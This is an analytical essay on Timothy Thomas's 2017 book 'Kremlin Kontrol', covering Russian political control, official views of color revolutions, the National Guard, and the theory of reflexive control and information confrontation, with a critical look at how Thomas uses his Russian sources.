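# Timothy L. Thomas's "Kremlin Kontrol" (2017): control, color revolutions and information confrontation in Russian political and military thought

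## The book, its author and its Russian sources

*Kremlin Kontrol: Russia's Political-Military Reality* (2017) is a book about Russian politics and military thought by Timothy L. Thomas, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel and a prolific reader of Russian military journals. The US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a center for unclassified research on foreign armed forces at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, published it. Thomas argues that Vladimir Putin's government lacks political legitimacy, fears street protests, and keeps itself in power through patriotism and control. He also argues that Russian officers take a similar approach to war, working methodically to keep their own forces, their surroundings and an opponent's choices within limits they have set.

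The book's two parts follow the two halves of that thesis. Part One examines the means of political control that Putin continued or created during twelve years as president. Part Two is about the armed forces. Its subjects include command and control in the ordinary military sense (passing orders down and reports up) and the way Russian military analysts set "control parameters" over their environment. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, Thomas (2019) refers readers to pages 175 to 198 of the book for reflexive control, the Russian term for feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose, as if freely, what the controller wants.

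A claim about mentality connects the book's parts. Putin is a former officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and in *The Invention of Russia* the journalist Arkady Ostrovsky recounted a conversation in which the speaker summed up how such men think: "Anything you don’t control by definition represents a threat." But that remark is about secret policemen, and most Russian military theorists are soldiers. They trained in other schools and write for other readers, so separate evidence is needed to show that they share the outlook. Two years later, Thomas (2019) devoted part of the concluding chapter of *Russian Military Thought* to whether civilian and military thought patterns in Russia are similar.

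### Thomas's career and earlier books

Thomas served in the 82d Airborne Division and later worked at the Army's Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany. He headed its department of Soviet military-political affairs, according to a contributor's note in the *Journal of Information Warfare*; the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) lists his post as Director of Soviet Studies. By the winter of 1997 he was writing from FMSO. *Russian Information-Psychological Actions* (Thomas 1997) opens with an imaginary battle on Russia's southern border in July 1999, in which Russian loudspeakers play synthesized voices to "hypnotize" the enemy and holograms frighten him.

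Twenty years later Thomas was still at the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), and on March 15, 2017 he testified about Russian information warfare to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The chairwoman introduced him as the author of several books on Russian and Chinese information operations, according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Crafting an Information Warfare and Counter-Propaganda Strategy for the Emerging Security Environment* (2017). By mid-2019 he was writing for the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, with US European Command as his sponsor. FMSO continued to distribute his work, and its *FMSO Books* page lists six of his titles from 2019 to 2021, including one on China.

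FMSO began in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office, staffed by civilian scholars and foreign area officers, soldiers trained in the languages and politics of one region. It took its present name in 1991 and broadened its scope as the Soviet Union broke up. According to *The Russian Way of War*, a Small Wars Journal notice of a book by Thomas's colleagues Les Grau and Charles Bartles, the office favors topics that are "understudied or unconsidered." It belongs to the intelligence directorate of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, and many of its readers serve in the military. Its publications open with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

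*Kremlin Kontrol* followed two other large books by Thomas on the Russian military. The earlier was the Foreign Military Studies Office's *Recasting the Red Star* (2011), which he built around three themes, "tradition, technology, and toughness." In it he described the Defense Ministry's reforms, the Soviet culture of military thought behind them, Russian ideas about high-technology deception and information war, and the war with Georgia in August 2008. An Air Force information operations group paid for the first printing, and Training and Doctrine Command's intelligence staff paid for the second.

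Thomas (2015) followed with *Russia military strategy*, a book of more than 440 pages in three parts. The first part covers strategy, from Putin's personality to the way Russian officers reason. The second covers future war, including drones, electronic warfare, the new Aerospace Forces and cyber. The third covers geopolitics, with one chapter on the Russian buildup in the Arctic and one on Ukraine.

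Thomas's 2015 book already contained both elements of the 2017 thesis. It opens with a chapter that asks whether Putin is a patriot, a zealot or a threat, and its chapter on how officers think ends with a section called "Reflexing the Adversary and the Civilian Population." In that heading, Thomas names both the foreign enemy and the domestic public as targets of reflexive control. By his own page references, he gave the technique seven pages in 2015 and twenty-four in *Kremlin Kontrol*.

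### Reading Russian definitions

Thomas collects openly available Russian texts: articles from *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl'*), the Defense Ministry's theoretical journal, and from the journal of the Academy of Military Science, along with official doctrine, commanders' speeches and the defense press. Harold Orenstein translated many of the key documents into English for him. Thomas then picks a term and compares its definitions in date order to see which parts of the idea outlived the Soviet Union and which are new. In 2015, for example, he compared definitions of "strategy" from a 1971 officer's handbook, a 1983 Soviet military dictionary and a 2003 Russian military encyclopedia. Finally, he looks for the idea in recent operations, such as those in Ukraine or Syria.

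Others had studied Russian military terms before Thomas. Blank and Weitz, in *Russian Military Studies*, a memorial volume to which Thomas contributed, credit the analyst Mary Fitzgerald with working out the concrete meaning of terms such as "Revolution in Military Affairs" and so influencing American military thinking. The premise is that Russian military writers use their terms with some care, so a reader who learns the terms learns how these writers break a problem down.

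Russian military writing distinguishes the "forms" of warfare from its "methods", though the phrase "forms and methods" sounds redundant in English. A form is roughly the organized shape of military action, such as an operation, a battle or a strike. A method is how a commander carries out that action. One Russian source defines methods as the use of weaponry and military art, where military art means the inventive application of knowledge. A new weapon can therefore change the method without changing the form.

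Thomas puts forms and methods near the end of a chain of reasoning. Officers study the trends in recent wars and forecast how a future one may unfold. They estimate the correlation of forces, or the relative strength of the two sides, and look for the forms and methods that the forecast calls for. In his March 2017 testimony, Thomas illustrated part of this chain with current material. He told the subcommittee that Russian writers had noted that states were using nonmilitary measures more often than military ones, by a ratio of four to one, and that information technology let states engage an opponent from far away. Forecasts based on these trends led to what Thomas took to be a scenario for "new type warfare" by the General Staff, the central planning body of the Russian armed forces. In this scenario, an attacker disorients the victim state's leaders and spreads discontent among its people.

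In *Russian Military Thought* Thomas lists "forms and methods" among the Soviet-era concepts "still in vogue," and he finds Russian authors applying it to computer networks, aerospace defense and cyber operations. Valery Gerasimov, who became chief of the General Staff in 2012, spoke on the forms and methods of warfare at the Academy of Military Science in 2013, and he has kept asking the academy for new ideas about them. In the 2013 speech he was setting scholars a problem in words a Soviet officer would have recognized, though a reader who doesn't know the phrase may take the speech for the announcement of a new kind of war.

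Thomas argues against mirror-imaging, the habit of reading one's own concepts into a foreign military's thinking. He has in mind hybrid warfare (the blending of military and nonmilitary means), the grey zone (hostile acts short of open war) and anti-access/area denial (keeping an enemy's forces out of a region). He argues that Russian officers do without many Western concepts and may understand the ones they do use differently. For example, he summarizes Gerasimov's 2016 speech to the academy under the heading "U.S. Hybrid Issues and Counters to Them," where "hybrid" describes American conduct. An analyst who labels every Russian move "hybrid" may overlook ideas that Russian officers actually write about, such as disorganizing an opponent's command system.

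The warning also applies to *Kremlin Kontrol*. English uses "control" where Russian has at least two words. *Upravlenie* covers managing, steering and commanding, while *kontrol'* is closer to checking and supervision. Reflexive control and troop control are both *upravlenie*, but a regulator who inspects a broadcaster is exercising *kontrol'*. Some of the unity that Thomas finds between Kremlin politics and military staff work may therefore come from the English word he uses for both. The thesis could still be right, since people can share a habit without having a single word for it, but it would need evidence of what officials and officers do rather than a comparison of definitions.

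### From journal article to operation

An article in *Military Thought* is good evidence that an officer held a view and that the editors thought it worth printing. It is much weaker evidence that the General Staff adopted the view, and even weaker evidence that a brigade could act on it.

Thomas's 2019 paper on reflexive control lists seven Russian definitions or descriptions of the concept from 2002 to 2013, five of them from *Military Thought*. I. N. Vorobyov and V. A. Kiselev wrote two of the seven, and Aleksandr Raskin wrote or co-wrote another two, so a few authors account for more than half the list. Thomas concludes that Russian military planners consider reflexive control when they develop an operation. Taken alone, the quotations support only the weaker claim that several theorists thought planners should consider it.

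Thomas has stronger evidence than another article by Vorobyov and Kiselev in a Defense Ministry document and a reference work, which are signs that the idea of reflexive control has spread beyond its enthusiasts. In 2011 the ministry published a definition of information war that ends with forcing a state to make decisions in its opponents' interests. Thomas sees no difference between that clause and reflexive control, though he grants that a reader "had to know what one was looking for," because the idea is the same but the wording is only similar. In 2018 *Military Thought* published three volumes of military definitions, which include entries on reflexive control by name.

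How Thomas chooses among authors is less clear. In the 2015 book and again in 2019, he takes sole responsibility for the selection of material. He calls Vorobyov and Kiselev "well-respected" but does not say by whom. He also presents the seven definitions without saying how many articles he passed over. This matters because a search for a term finds the people who use it and misses officers who ignore reflexive control or consider it a fashionable name for ordinary deception. Thomas himself raises the possibility that Russian authorities publish some of this material partly to influence foreign readers.

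Thomas's work is more reliable where his sources disagree in public. His 2015 chapter on Putin contrasts the American writers David Remnick and John Mearsheimer, and then the Russian analysts Dmitri Trenin and Gleb Pavlovsky. A chapter of *Russian Military Thought* covers a 2017 debate among Russian specialists over whether nonmilitary means, including cyber capabilities, had changed what counts as war. There, readers can see the range of opinion and judge how representative any one quotation is.

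Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed a gap between military writing and performance. FMSO had introduced Thomas's 2019 study *Russian Combat Capabilities for 2020* by saying that Russia's military prowess had increased significantly under Gerasimov and the defense minister, Sergey Shoygu, but the invasion revealed severe shortages of skill, discipline and equipment. Kirill Shamiev's *Imperfect Equilibrium* (2026) attributes these shortages partly to politics, because officers dominated defense policy and a military that looked obedient often blocked the reforms civilians wanted. Shamiev told Russia.Post that in 22 years under Putin the Kremlin had failed to get armed forces of the quality it wanted.

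The journals still have value. An army can have inventive theorists and badly trained battalions at the same time, and a foreign analyst would want to know about both. Thomas's colleagues Grau and Bartles wrote about how the Russian Ground Forces are organized, how they fight and what equipment they are getting, while Thomas wrote about the theorists. His books explain what Russian officers hope to do to an opponent and the reasoning behind it, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether the officers will succeed.

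Thomas's selection matters all the more because many of his readers cannot check it. Kamphuis (2018) discussed in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator* what reflexive control might mean for Dutch troops in the Baltics. Kamphuis explained that the original literature is all in Russian, which Kamphuis does not read, and worked from Dutch and English publications, naming Thomas as a source. Such a reader's picture of the Russian debate depends largely on the passages Thomas picked.

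## Political control and the fear of color revolutions

Part One of *Kremlin Kontrol* starts from Thomas's claim that authoritarian regimes are insecure by nature, tend to see Western democracies as an existential threat to their way of ruling, and fear any opposition or street protest. In Russia, the government fears a "color revolution", a mass protest movement that topples a government, as in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. Thomas thinks Moscow often appears to consider this threat as important as the one from the Islamic State on its southern border. Because authoritarian rulers also lack legitimacy, they fall back on patriotism and control.

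A ruler can be popular and still lack an accepted way of leaving office, as in Russia. In *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026), the Warsaw research institute OSW finds no sign that Putin intends to choose a successor, since rivalry over the choice could destabilize the system. A government with no safe way of changing its leader has reason to worry about mass protests, whether or not foreigners are behind them.

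But insecurity alone doesn't explain why a government would turn to control, since it could also make concessions, buy off its critics or share power with them. Thomas explains the choice of control with the remark he takes from Ostrovsky, whose speaker adds that "a KGB officer is always a KGB officer." Such an officer would see an independent newspaper as a danger even before it printed anything.

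The remark is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, and it explains policy only if such men make policy. *The Militarization of the Russian Elite under Putin* estimates that people from the military and security services made up about one-seventh of the political elite in 2002 and one-fifth at their peak in 2008, roughly half the share that scholars and journalists commonly reported. Those figures weaken any claim about the elite as a whole more than they weaken a claim about Putin himself.

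### The National Guard and other instruments

One of the book's chapters on the instruments of control covers the National Guard (Rosgvardiya), an internal security force that Putin created in 2016. Thomas calls it "Putin's Palace Guard of Control", a phrase that also appears in the title of a podcast reading, *Chapter 1 The National Guard*. The podcast's narrator describes the book as an account of how Putin set up controls to monitor the population and to keep the intelligence agencies and the military from moving against him. Thomas's subject therefore includes threats from within the state as well as street protest.

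Russian officials were open about the Guard's purpose. *Adviser To Russia's National Guard Forces* (2017), published by MEMRI, an American organization that translates foreign media, presents a May 2017 article by Yuri Baluyevsky, an adviser to the Guard's commander. Baluyevsky explained that the Guard's role was to prevent color revolutions in Russia. That same month, Putin signed a decree that lets him place army units under the Guard's operational control. Golts (2017), in *The Russian Army to Be Subordinated to the National Guard*, thought that Putin probably signed the whole decree for the sake of that provision.

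The Guard has since become more like an army. It has about 180,000 personnel, from riot police to interior troops with their own tanks and artillery, according to The Spectator's *Is Putin paving the way for a crackdown?* (2026). In February 2026 Putin gave it a separate headquarters, which The Moscow Times' *Putin Expands Rosgvardia's Role* (2026) describes as a General Staff responsible for combat readiness and intelligence. The Guard remains outside the Defense Ministry's chain of command, but Shanghaisky, in *The Evolution of the Russian National Guard*, doesn't consider it a serious rival to the armed forces. Putin has also enlarged the central staff of his bodyguards, the Federal Protective Service, four times since ordering the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Meduza's *For the fourth time since ordering the full-scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026).

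Other wartime measures reach further into civilian life. Hosaka (2026), in *Constrained yet Dangerous*, describes control over communications and repression in the name of fighting extremism as the work of the Second Service of the FSB, the KGB's domestic successor. The state also keeps a register of "undesirable" organizations, and Russians who support one risk prosecution. Swissinfo reported that by mid-2026 the register had more than 350 entries, including media outlets, universities and think tanks.

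### What Russian officials mean by a color revolution

In ordinary English, the term refers to a few events, which the Moscow Times' *People Power Keeps Putin Awake at Night* (2015) lists as the mainly nonviolent revolutions against authoritarian regimes in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine, Lebanon and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005. Scholars disagree about how to classify them. Solovei, in *Color Revolutions and Russia*, asks whether they were a second wave of the "velvet revolutions" of 1989 or a new type peculiar to post-Soviet states. *Color revolutions virus and authoritarian antidots* starts its explanation with domestic politics. It argues that opposition movements won by turning popular disenchantment around a disputed election into a force that could dislodge the regime, and that later movements failed where governments had studied the early cases and learned to counter them.

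Russian officials use "color revolution" to mean a Western technique of regime change. Their definition includes foreign direction, so an official who applies the label to a protest is also saying that the West organized it. Scholars can use the term and still investigate what caused the event.

Gerasimov presented this view to foreign officers in May 2014, a few months after protesters in Kyiv had brought down Ukraine's president. At the third Moscow Conference on International Security, he tried to show that the West had been involved in 25 color revolutions across the Middle East, Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe, according to Eurasia Review. Russian officers described such revolutions as a new American and European approach to warfare, with low costs and few casualties. Russia's National Security Strategy first mentioned color revolutions in 2015, as a threat to state security,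 according to the NATO Defense College. The strategy is more consequential than a conference speech because agencies can cite it when they ask for money and powers.

A. S. Brychkov and G. A. Nikonorov explained the military reasoning in the journal of the Academy of Military Science. Their article appeared in English as the Foreign Military Studies Office's *Color Revolutions in Russia*. They write that before its collapse the USSR invested everything in its armed forces and waited for the shooting to start, but "the adversary that defeated us did so without resorting to combat." They expect the same adversary to try again. In their account, the United States instigates and finances color revolutions, nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) carry them out, and election observers allege fraud to bring people onto the streets. They advise the government to stop such a protest early, or better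 still to "nip it in the bud."

Their evidence is poor. They say that NGOs in Russia received more than 70 billion rubles in 2014, well over a billion dollars at the time, and that foreign-controlled NGOs received close to $10 million in 2015, but they don't explain the gap. Tom Wilhelm of FMSO points out in a foreword that their approach rules out any homegrown wish for Western-style democracy.

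Brychkov and Nikonorov conclude, however, that a color revolution can't happen to a government that runs its internal and external policy well, and that no special forces can make up for a government's mistakes at home. If they are right, the National Guard is at best a backup to good policy.

Sergey Shoygu, the former defense minister and now secretary of Russia's Security Council, gave a fuller version in *Принцип разрушения неугодных* (2026), or "The Principle of Destroying the Undesirable", which Izvestia (2026) published on June 18. He divides a color revolution into three stages. In the first, outsiders spend from a few months to five years building a protest movement. The second consists of coordinated demonstrations and civil disobedience, lasting from weeks to three years. In the third, the victorious opposition takes over the state and seeks recognition abroad. He says the signs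 that a color revolution has begun are coordinated mass protests in major cities, foreign pressure on leaders to make concessions, media attacks that demonize those leaders, and widespread calls for regime change. He sees all the signs of preparation in Serbia, where he says the number of NGOs has doubled in ten years to 38,000. He also expects organizers to use artificial intelligence to find vulnerable members of ruling elites and to aim messages at particular groups.

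It is hard to think of a large protest that would fail this test. A rigged election could produce every sign on Shoygu's list, including the foreign pressure, without any foreign organizer. If a government contains the protests or talks to the protesters, he expects the instigators to turn to violence. He says the organizers increasingly hide foreign money in offshore accounts and cryptocurrency, which would explain why nobody could find it. He also writes that color revolutions are possible only in countries that are democratic by Western standards, but later that no state is immune, whatever its political regime. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov likewise told a conference on Central Asian security that October that "absolutely any country" could fall victim, as Shamova (2026) reported in *Лавров предупредил об угрозе цветных революций Запада для любой страны*.

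### Belief, pretext or both

Even if Moscow sincerely believes that the West organizes color revolutions, the belief may be false, and it may have little effect on Russian policy.

The weakest part of the Russian case is the claim that the West directs color revolutions. Brychkov and Nikonorov name real funders, including the US Agency for International Development and the National Democratic Institute. But paying for civic groups or election monitors is very different from directing an uprising, and their article offers no evidence of direction. Shoygu concedes that the mistakes of a country's leaders help a color revolution succeed, which leaves room for ordinary domestic anger as a large part of the explanation.

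One reason to think the Kremlin sincerely fears color revolutions is the information it receives. Treisman (2017) observes that the heads of the security services control most of that flow and had warned that the CIA was planning a color revolution in Moscow. The Arab Spring and the Russian protests of 2011–12 then appeared to prove them right. The suspicion is also much older than Putin. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the tsarist secret police already assumed that internal threats came from foreign plots.

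Eurasia Review connects Putin's remark that "we remember 1999 very well" with the protests that brought down Slobodan Milošević, but those protests took place in 2000, the year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia. If Putin thinks of the bombing and the protests as one event, he may find it hard to distinguish a street protest from a foreign attack.

Military action is better evidence of Moscow's fear of color revolutions than speeches are. In January 2022 a Russian-led alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, sent troops to Kazakhstan after a jump in fuel prices set off protests. It had turned down requests for help from Kyrgyzstan in 2010 and Armenia in 2020. Fear that a color revolution might spread to the region's most stable authoritarian state seems to have been a major reason for the difference. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because Kazakhstan's rulers exploited Moscow's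 preference for the status quo during what quickly became a fight within their own elite.

Those who see a pretext can point to the people Russia punishes. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Rights Group OVD-Info Designated Extremist* (2026) reports that on June 4, 2026 officials added OVD-Info and 35 other organizations to the state's list of extremists. OVD-Info, which provides legal help, began in 2011 in response to a mass crackdown on peaceful protest. Banning it makes it easier to jail protesters, whoever organized them. A believer in Shoygu's theory would reply that NGOs are where one should look for foreign handlers, so the ban alone can't settle the matter. A Russian lawyer told Swissinfo that the authorities can apply the law on undesirable organizations selectively, against whomever they choose. One would expect such a law if the threat were a pretext, but frightened officials might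 also want it.

The security services have their own interest in warning of this threat. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, one speaker argued that they now have a monopoly on defining state security, and that the FSB justifies turning off the internet by citing Ukrainian drones and forbidden information on Telegram. But this doesn't necessarily mean the services dictate policy. Mark Galeotti, on the podcast In Moscow's Shadows, says he knows of no case in which they forced Putin to abandon one policy for another.

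Records of private discussions would best show whether the fear is sincere or a pretext. Minutes of closed Security Council meetings would suggest sincerity if officials treated foreign organizers as a practical problem and argued over how to find them, while an order to invent a foreign link after an arrest would suggest pretext. Without such records, a mixture seems most likely. Russia's leaders fear losing power to a crowd, they probably believe the West would help the crowd, and they apply the label to many people they have little reason to suspect.

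Thomas's argument requires only that Russia's leaders fear mass protest. A president with that fear would want a National Guard even if he privately thought the claim that the CIA is behind color revolutions was nonsense, so the Guard's existence can't show that the belief about the West drives policy.

### Whether control held after 2022

The war in Ukraine put the system under much greater strain than it had faced when Thomas wrote. In *Wartime Russian Civil-Military Relations*, Waller and Overfield (2025), researchers at the American nonprofit CNA, describe an "unprecedented disruption" between the political leadership and the military. They trace part of it to "political-military barons", leaders of irregular armed groups with personal ties to the regime's decision-makers. The most prominent of them, Yevgeny Prigozhin of the Wagner Group, led a failed rebellion in June 2023. Unlike a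 color revolution, this was an armed challenge from a man who had risen through the Kremlin's own patronage.

To explain the Kremlin's recovery, CNA (2025) points to larger welfare benefits for soldiers and arms-industry staff, and to censorship and other legal measures that the leadership adopted preventively to demobilize civilian opponents of the invasion. After the rebellion, the Kremlin also removed dozens of senior Defense Ministry officials. CNA judged the system stable and resilient as of April 2025, but warned that a major fall in available money could upset it, because some social and elite groups were loyal only while they received material benefits and believed in victory. Thomas's two supports, patriotism and control, do not include these material benefits.

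Keeping control may also make the army worse. Waller and Overfield expect the Kremlin's concern with loyalty and coup-proofing (arranging the armed forces so that nobody can use them to seize power) to hinder military reform. CNA's *The Future of Russia's Military Elite* (2026) found that commanders of military districts now last one year on average, which leaves them little time to learn the job or build a loyal following. A president who feared his generals might welcome the lack of a following, but the turnover is weak evidence of deliberate coup-proofing, because CNA ties the first wave of removals to poor battlefield performance and the leadership of the General Staff has kept its posts throughout the war.

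Forecasts differ on how long the arrangement can last. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2025) described a regime that appeared unshakable and had almost completely neutralized civil society, but with tensions building beneath the surface. OSW expected little change unless Russia suffered military defeat or a deep economic crisis, or Putin became physically unable to rule. By June 2026, Kuzio (2026) was arguing in *A Perfect Storm* that Russia was losing the war and that this might lead to regime change. Kuzio's evidence includes military bloggers, nationalists and former Kremlin supporters who now openly debate a change of leader. Few of them resemble the pro-Western activists in Shoygu's article.

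## Military control, reflexive control and information confrontation

Part Two of *Kremlin Kontrol* uses "control" to mean both command and control of one's own forces and the "control parameters" that Russian analysts establish over their environment, in the words of the summary on the Foreign Military Studies Office's *FMSO Bookshelf*. A parameter here is roughly a limit on what can happen. An analyst narrows the range of situations his commander might have to face by forecasting how a war may open and comparing the strength of the two sides. Giles (2016), in *Handbook of Russian Information Warfare*, quotes the British analyst Charles Blandy on how the General Staff does this. Its planners follow the principle that "foresight implies control". They fix the objective first, then work backwards to their present position, setting subsidiary goals along the way. Staff officers in many armies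 plan backwards from an objective, but it is more distinctively Russian to plan the enemy's own choices as well.

That step joins the two senses of control. The theorists Vorobyov and Kiselev wrote in 2011 that troop control was turning into battle control, "which means reflexive control of enemy actions." In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin argued that controlling the enemy matters as much as controlling one's own troops. They proposed a dedicated force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise the commander. Their proposal suggests the Russian military had no such force at the time, or none that they could mention in print. Thomas cites both articles in his 2019 paper on reflexive control.

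### What reflexive control means

Soviet researchers began work on reflexive control in the early 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre, whom many consider its founder and who later moved to the West, was studying games in which each player reasons about the other's reasoning. He defined reflexive control as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another", according to Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004). Major General M. D. Ionov took up the subject in the 1970s. No Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term then, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead.

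Later military definitions of reflexive control differ in whether they specify a mechanism. Colonel S. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that the controlling side transmits "motives and grounds" that lead the enemy to a decision unfavorable to himself. Like Lefebvre, he describes a mechanism in which the enemy makes the decision himself, using the grounds he has been given. A. V. Raskin and V. S. Pelyak wrote in 2005 that the objective is to help one's own mission by "adversely affecting the opposing side's decision-making." They specify only an effect, which an officer could also produce by jamming the enemy's radios.

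Authors who describe only the mechanism of reflexive control give it four steps. Planners first model the opposing commander's "filter", Leonenko's term for the concepts, knowledge and experience with which a commander separates true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. They study his favorite tactics, biography and habits to find the filter's weak link. They then choose a stimulus that will pass through the filter and make the desired decision look sensible. Next they deliver it in what Russian authors now call an "information packet", which may hide a real situation or describe one that doesn't exist. Finally, the commander must reach the decision independently, and the planners keep secret that it is the one they want.

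### An illustration with two roads

In an invented example, a defender has one reserve to cover two roads, north and south, and thinks an attack equally likely on either. The attacker plans to use the south road. He knows that the defender trusts reports from local drivers, so he arranges for drivers to see military trucks on the north road. The defender judges that such sightings have an 80% chance of occurring if the attack is coming by the north road and a 20% chance if it is coming by the south. Because the sightings are four times as likely in the first case, his even odds become 4 to 1. He now thinks there is an 80% chance that the attack will come by the north road, and he moves his reserve there.

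The defender was not threatened and his arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that nobody had staged the sightings. To deceive him, the attacker needed to know how much weight he gave to such reports and how sure he had to be before committing the reserve. If the defender had waited until he was 90% sure, he would have kept the reserve in place, and the deception with the trucks would have failed.

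Now suppose the defender thinks there is an even chance that an attacker coming by the south would stage sightings in the north. The chance of sightings given a southern attack rises from 20% to 60%, and the odds of a northern attack fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. If he is certain that a southern attacker would stage them, his belief in a northern attack drops to 44%. Suspicion mostly makes the reports worthless to him. To learn more, he would have to detect the fakery, perhaps by discovering that the trucks are empty. Even then, an attacker who expected him to look might have sent empty trucks up the road he planned to use.

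Leonenko ranked opponents by how many layers of such reasoning they manage, which he called the degree of reflex. A side that ignores its opponent has degree zero, and a side that models its opponent but assumes it is not being modeled in return has degree one. The trusting defender has degree one, the attacker who exploits that trust has degree two, and the defender who suspects a plant has degree three. In Thomas's account, the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning, but that can't be quite right. If the sightings are genuine and the attack is coming through the north, the suspicious defender may send his reserve the wrong way, while the trusting one sends his to the right place. Being one layer ahead of the actual opponent is an advantage, but being further ahead can be worse.

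Russian authors have also considered how reflexive control can fail. Ionov warned that the enemy may discover the attempt and respond with reflexive control of his own, and that better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely. F. Chausov, a naval officer, proposed measuring the risk as the difference between a plan's guaranteed effectiveness, whatever the enemy does, and its projected effectiveness if the enemy acts as expected. If the southern attack succeeds 90% of the time when the defender is deceived into putting his reserve in the north, but 30% of the time when the reserve is in the south, the risk is 60 percentage points.

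Thomas's fullest real example is domestic. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the parliament building in Moscow while supporters gathered outside. The security services reputedly let the crowd overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", the speaker Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out and urged the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. The timing suggests that the broadcast influenced them, but they might have sent the excited crowd to the station anyway, and nothing in the story shows what they thought when they heard the broadcast.

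### Deception, coercion and perception management

Much reflexive control uses deception, as the attacker in the example did, but a planner can also steer an opponent with accurate information, for instance by letting him see a force that is too strong to attack. Colonel S. A. Komov's 1997 list includes deception alongside methods such as exhaustion, provocation and overloading the enemy with messages. Deception can also occur without reflexive control, as when a net hides a tank from a pilot without leading him to any particular decision. Giles agrees that reflexive control is much broader than deception. He compares it to a skillful cross-examination, in which a barrister leads the witness to give up one good option after another until only bad ones remain.

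In coercion, unlike reflexive control, the victim knows what the other side wants and gives way because refusing would be worse. A NATO Defense College paper combines the two ideas when it describes "latently forcing" an adversary to act voluntarily. Russian authors also mix them. In a 2002 definition by Stanislav Ermak and Aleksandr Raskin, the enemy accepts a disadvantageous decision "knowingly", and Ionov's list of methods includes ultimatums, limited strikes and an official declaration of war. An ultimatum is ordinary coercion if its author wants the enemy to comply, but it would fit Lefebvre's definition if the author secretly wanted a refusal, perhaps as a pretext for attack.

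Perception management, the Western term for shaping what an audience believes, is harder to separate from reflexive control. Thomas wrote in 2004 that the two concepts are close in meaning, except that reflexive control tries to control a subject more than manage one. That distinction is thin, but the example of the two roads suggests a firmer one. Reflexive control succeeds only if the defender makes the decision the attacker wants. If he believes the attack will come in the north but still keeps his reserve in the middle, the attacker has managed his perception without controlling him.

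Giles and Thomas disagree about whether the term "reflexive control" is still current in Russia. According to Giles, Western authors now use it far more often than Russian ones do. He thinks "perception management" has at least partly replaced it in Russian public discussion, while the Russian phrase now refers mainly to reflective practice in education and personnel management. He keeps the term only because he has no better one. Thomas, writing three years later, calls reflexive control "strictly a Russian concept" and cites military articles on it from 2013, 2015 and 2017.

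Those articles show that some officers still used the term in its military sense. They don't resolve Giles's point about how often it was used, and neither he nor Thomas offers a count. A yearly count of the phrase in *Military Thought* would show how common it is, but the idea could still survive under other names. Ionov had to use another name in the 1970s, and Komov called the same techniques "intellectual" methods of information warfare. These other names support Thomas's view but also make it harder to test, because almost any passage about influencing an enemy can then count as evidence for it.

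### The phishing of Navalny's supporters

A case that Thomas takes from *The Red Web*, a book by Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, illustrates the problem of breadth. In 2012, supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received e-mails offering "Instructions for your actions in the rally against Putin." The attached document contained malicious code that overwrote their files and eventually crashed their computers. Thomas counts this as reflexive control because recipients who opened the file thought they were acting for themselves but were really acting for the authorities. He treats the authorities as the senders but gives no evidence that they were.

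The e-mails fit the four steps. The sender knew what these people wanted to read, wrote a message to match and left them to open it. But opening the document helped the sender only because it ran harmful code, which the recipients never chose to run. In the two-road example, by contrast, the attacker wants the defender to move the reserve, and the defender knows that he is moving it. If the e-mails count as reflexive control, so does every fraudulent message from a fake bank, and the term no longer means anything more specific than trickery.

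Thomas could reply that the Russians define reflexive control this broadly themselves. Ionov lists the Trojan Horse as a method, and Chausov in 2017 included virus attacks and electronic jamming. That is a fair defense of Thomas as a reporter of Russian usage, but analysts need a definition that excludes some cases. Thomas advises them always to consider reflexive control when they examine Russian operations, though he grants that Russia doesn't use it constantly. With a definition this broad, they will nearly always find it. A better test for the e-mails would be whether the sender wanted the recipients to make a political decision, such as staying away from the rally. Thomas's account doesn't mention any such aim.

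### Information confrontation and the 2011 definition

Russian authors place reflexive control within information confrontation (*informatsionnoye protivoborstvo*), the rivalry between states through information, which targets both computers and people's minds. Giles explains that, in this view, loading corrupted data onto a computer from a flash drive is no different in principle from planting a false story in a newspaper. Russian sources debate at length how information confrontation differs from information war (*informatsionnaya voyna*), but Giles finds that the difference has little practical importance and uses "information war" for both.

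Information confrontation has a technical side, which concerns systems that collect, process and transmit information, and a psychological side, which concerns soldiers and the population. Vladimir Kvachkov, a former military intelligence officer, writes in a textbook that states wage the psychological kind permanently and the technical kind only in wars and armed conflicts. Giles thinks some operations of both kinds go on all the time. He also warns against equating the technical side with "cyber", because a hacker who steals and publishes a politician's letters is trying to influence how people think.

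The psychological side has the longer history in Russian writing. Pynnöniemi writes in *Information-Psychological Warfare in Russian Security Strategy* that it has been a major theme of military science since at least the 1960s, when reflexive control theory was taking shape. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* likewise traces recent Russian practice to Soviet concepts and finds no theoretical innovation in it. The fear of color revolutions also enters military thought through the psychological side. The Carnegie Endowment cites a retired colonel's view that opponents have rarely defeated Russia except "from within", by information and psychological effects.

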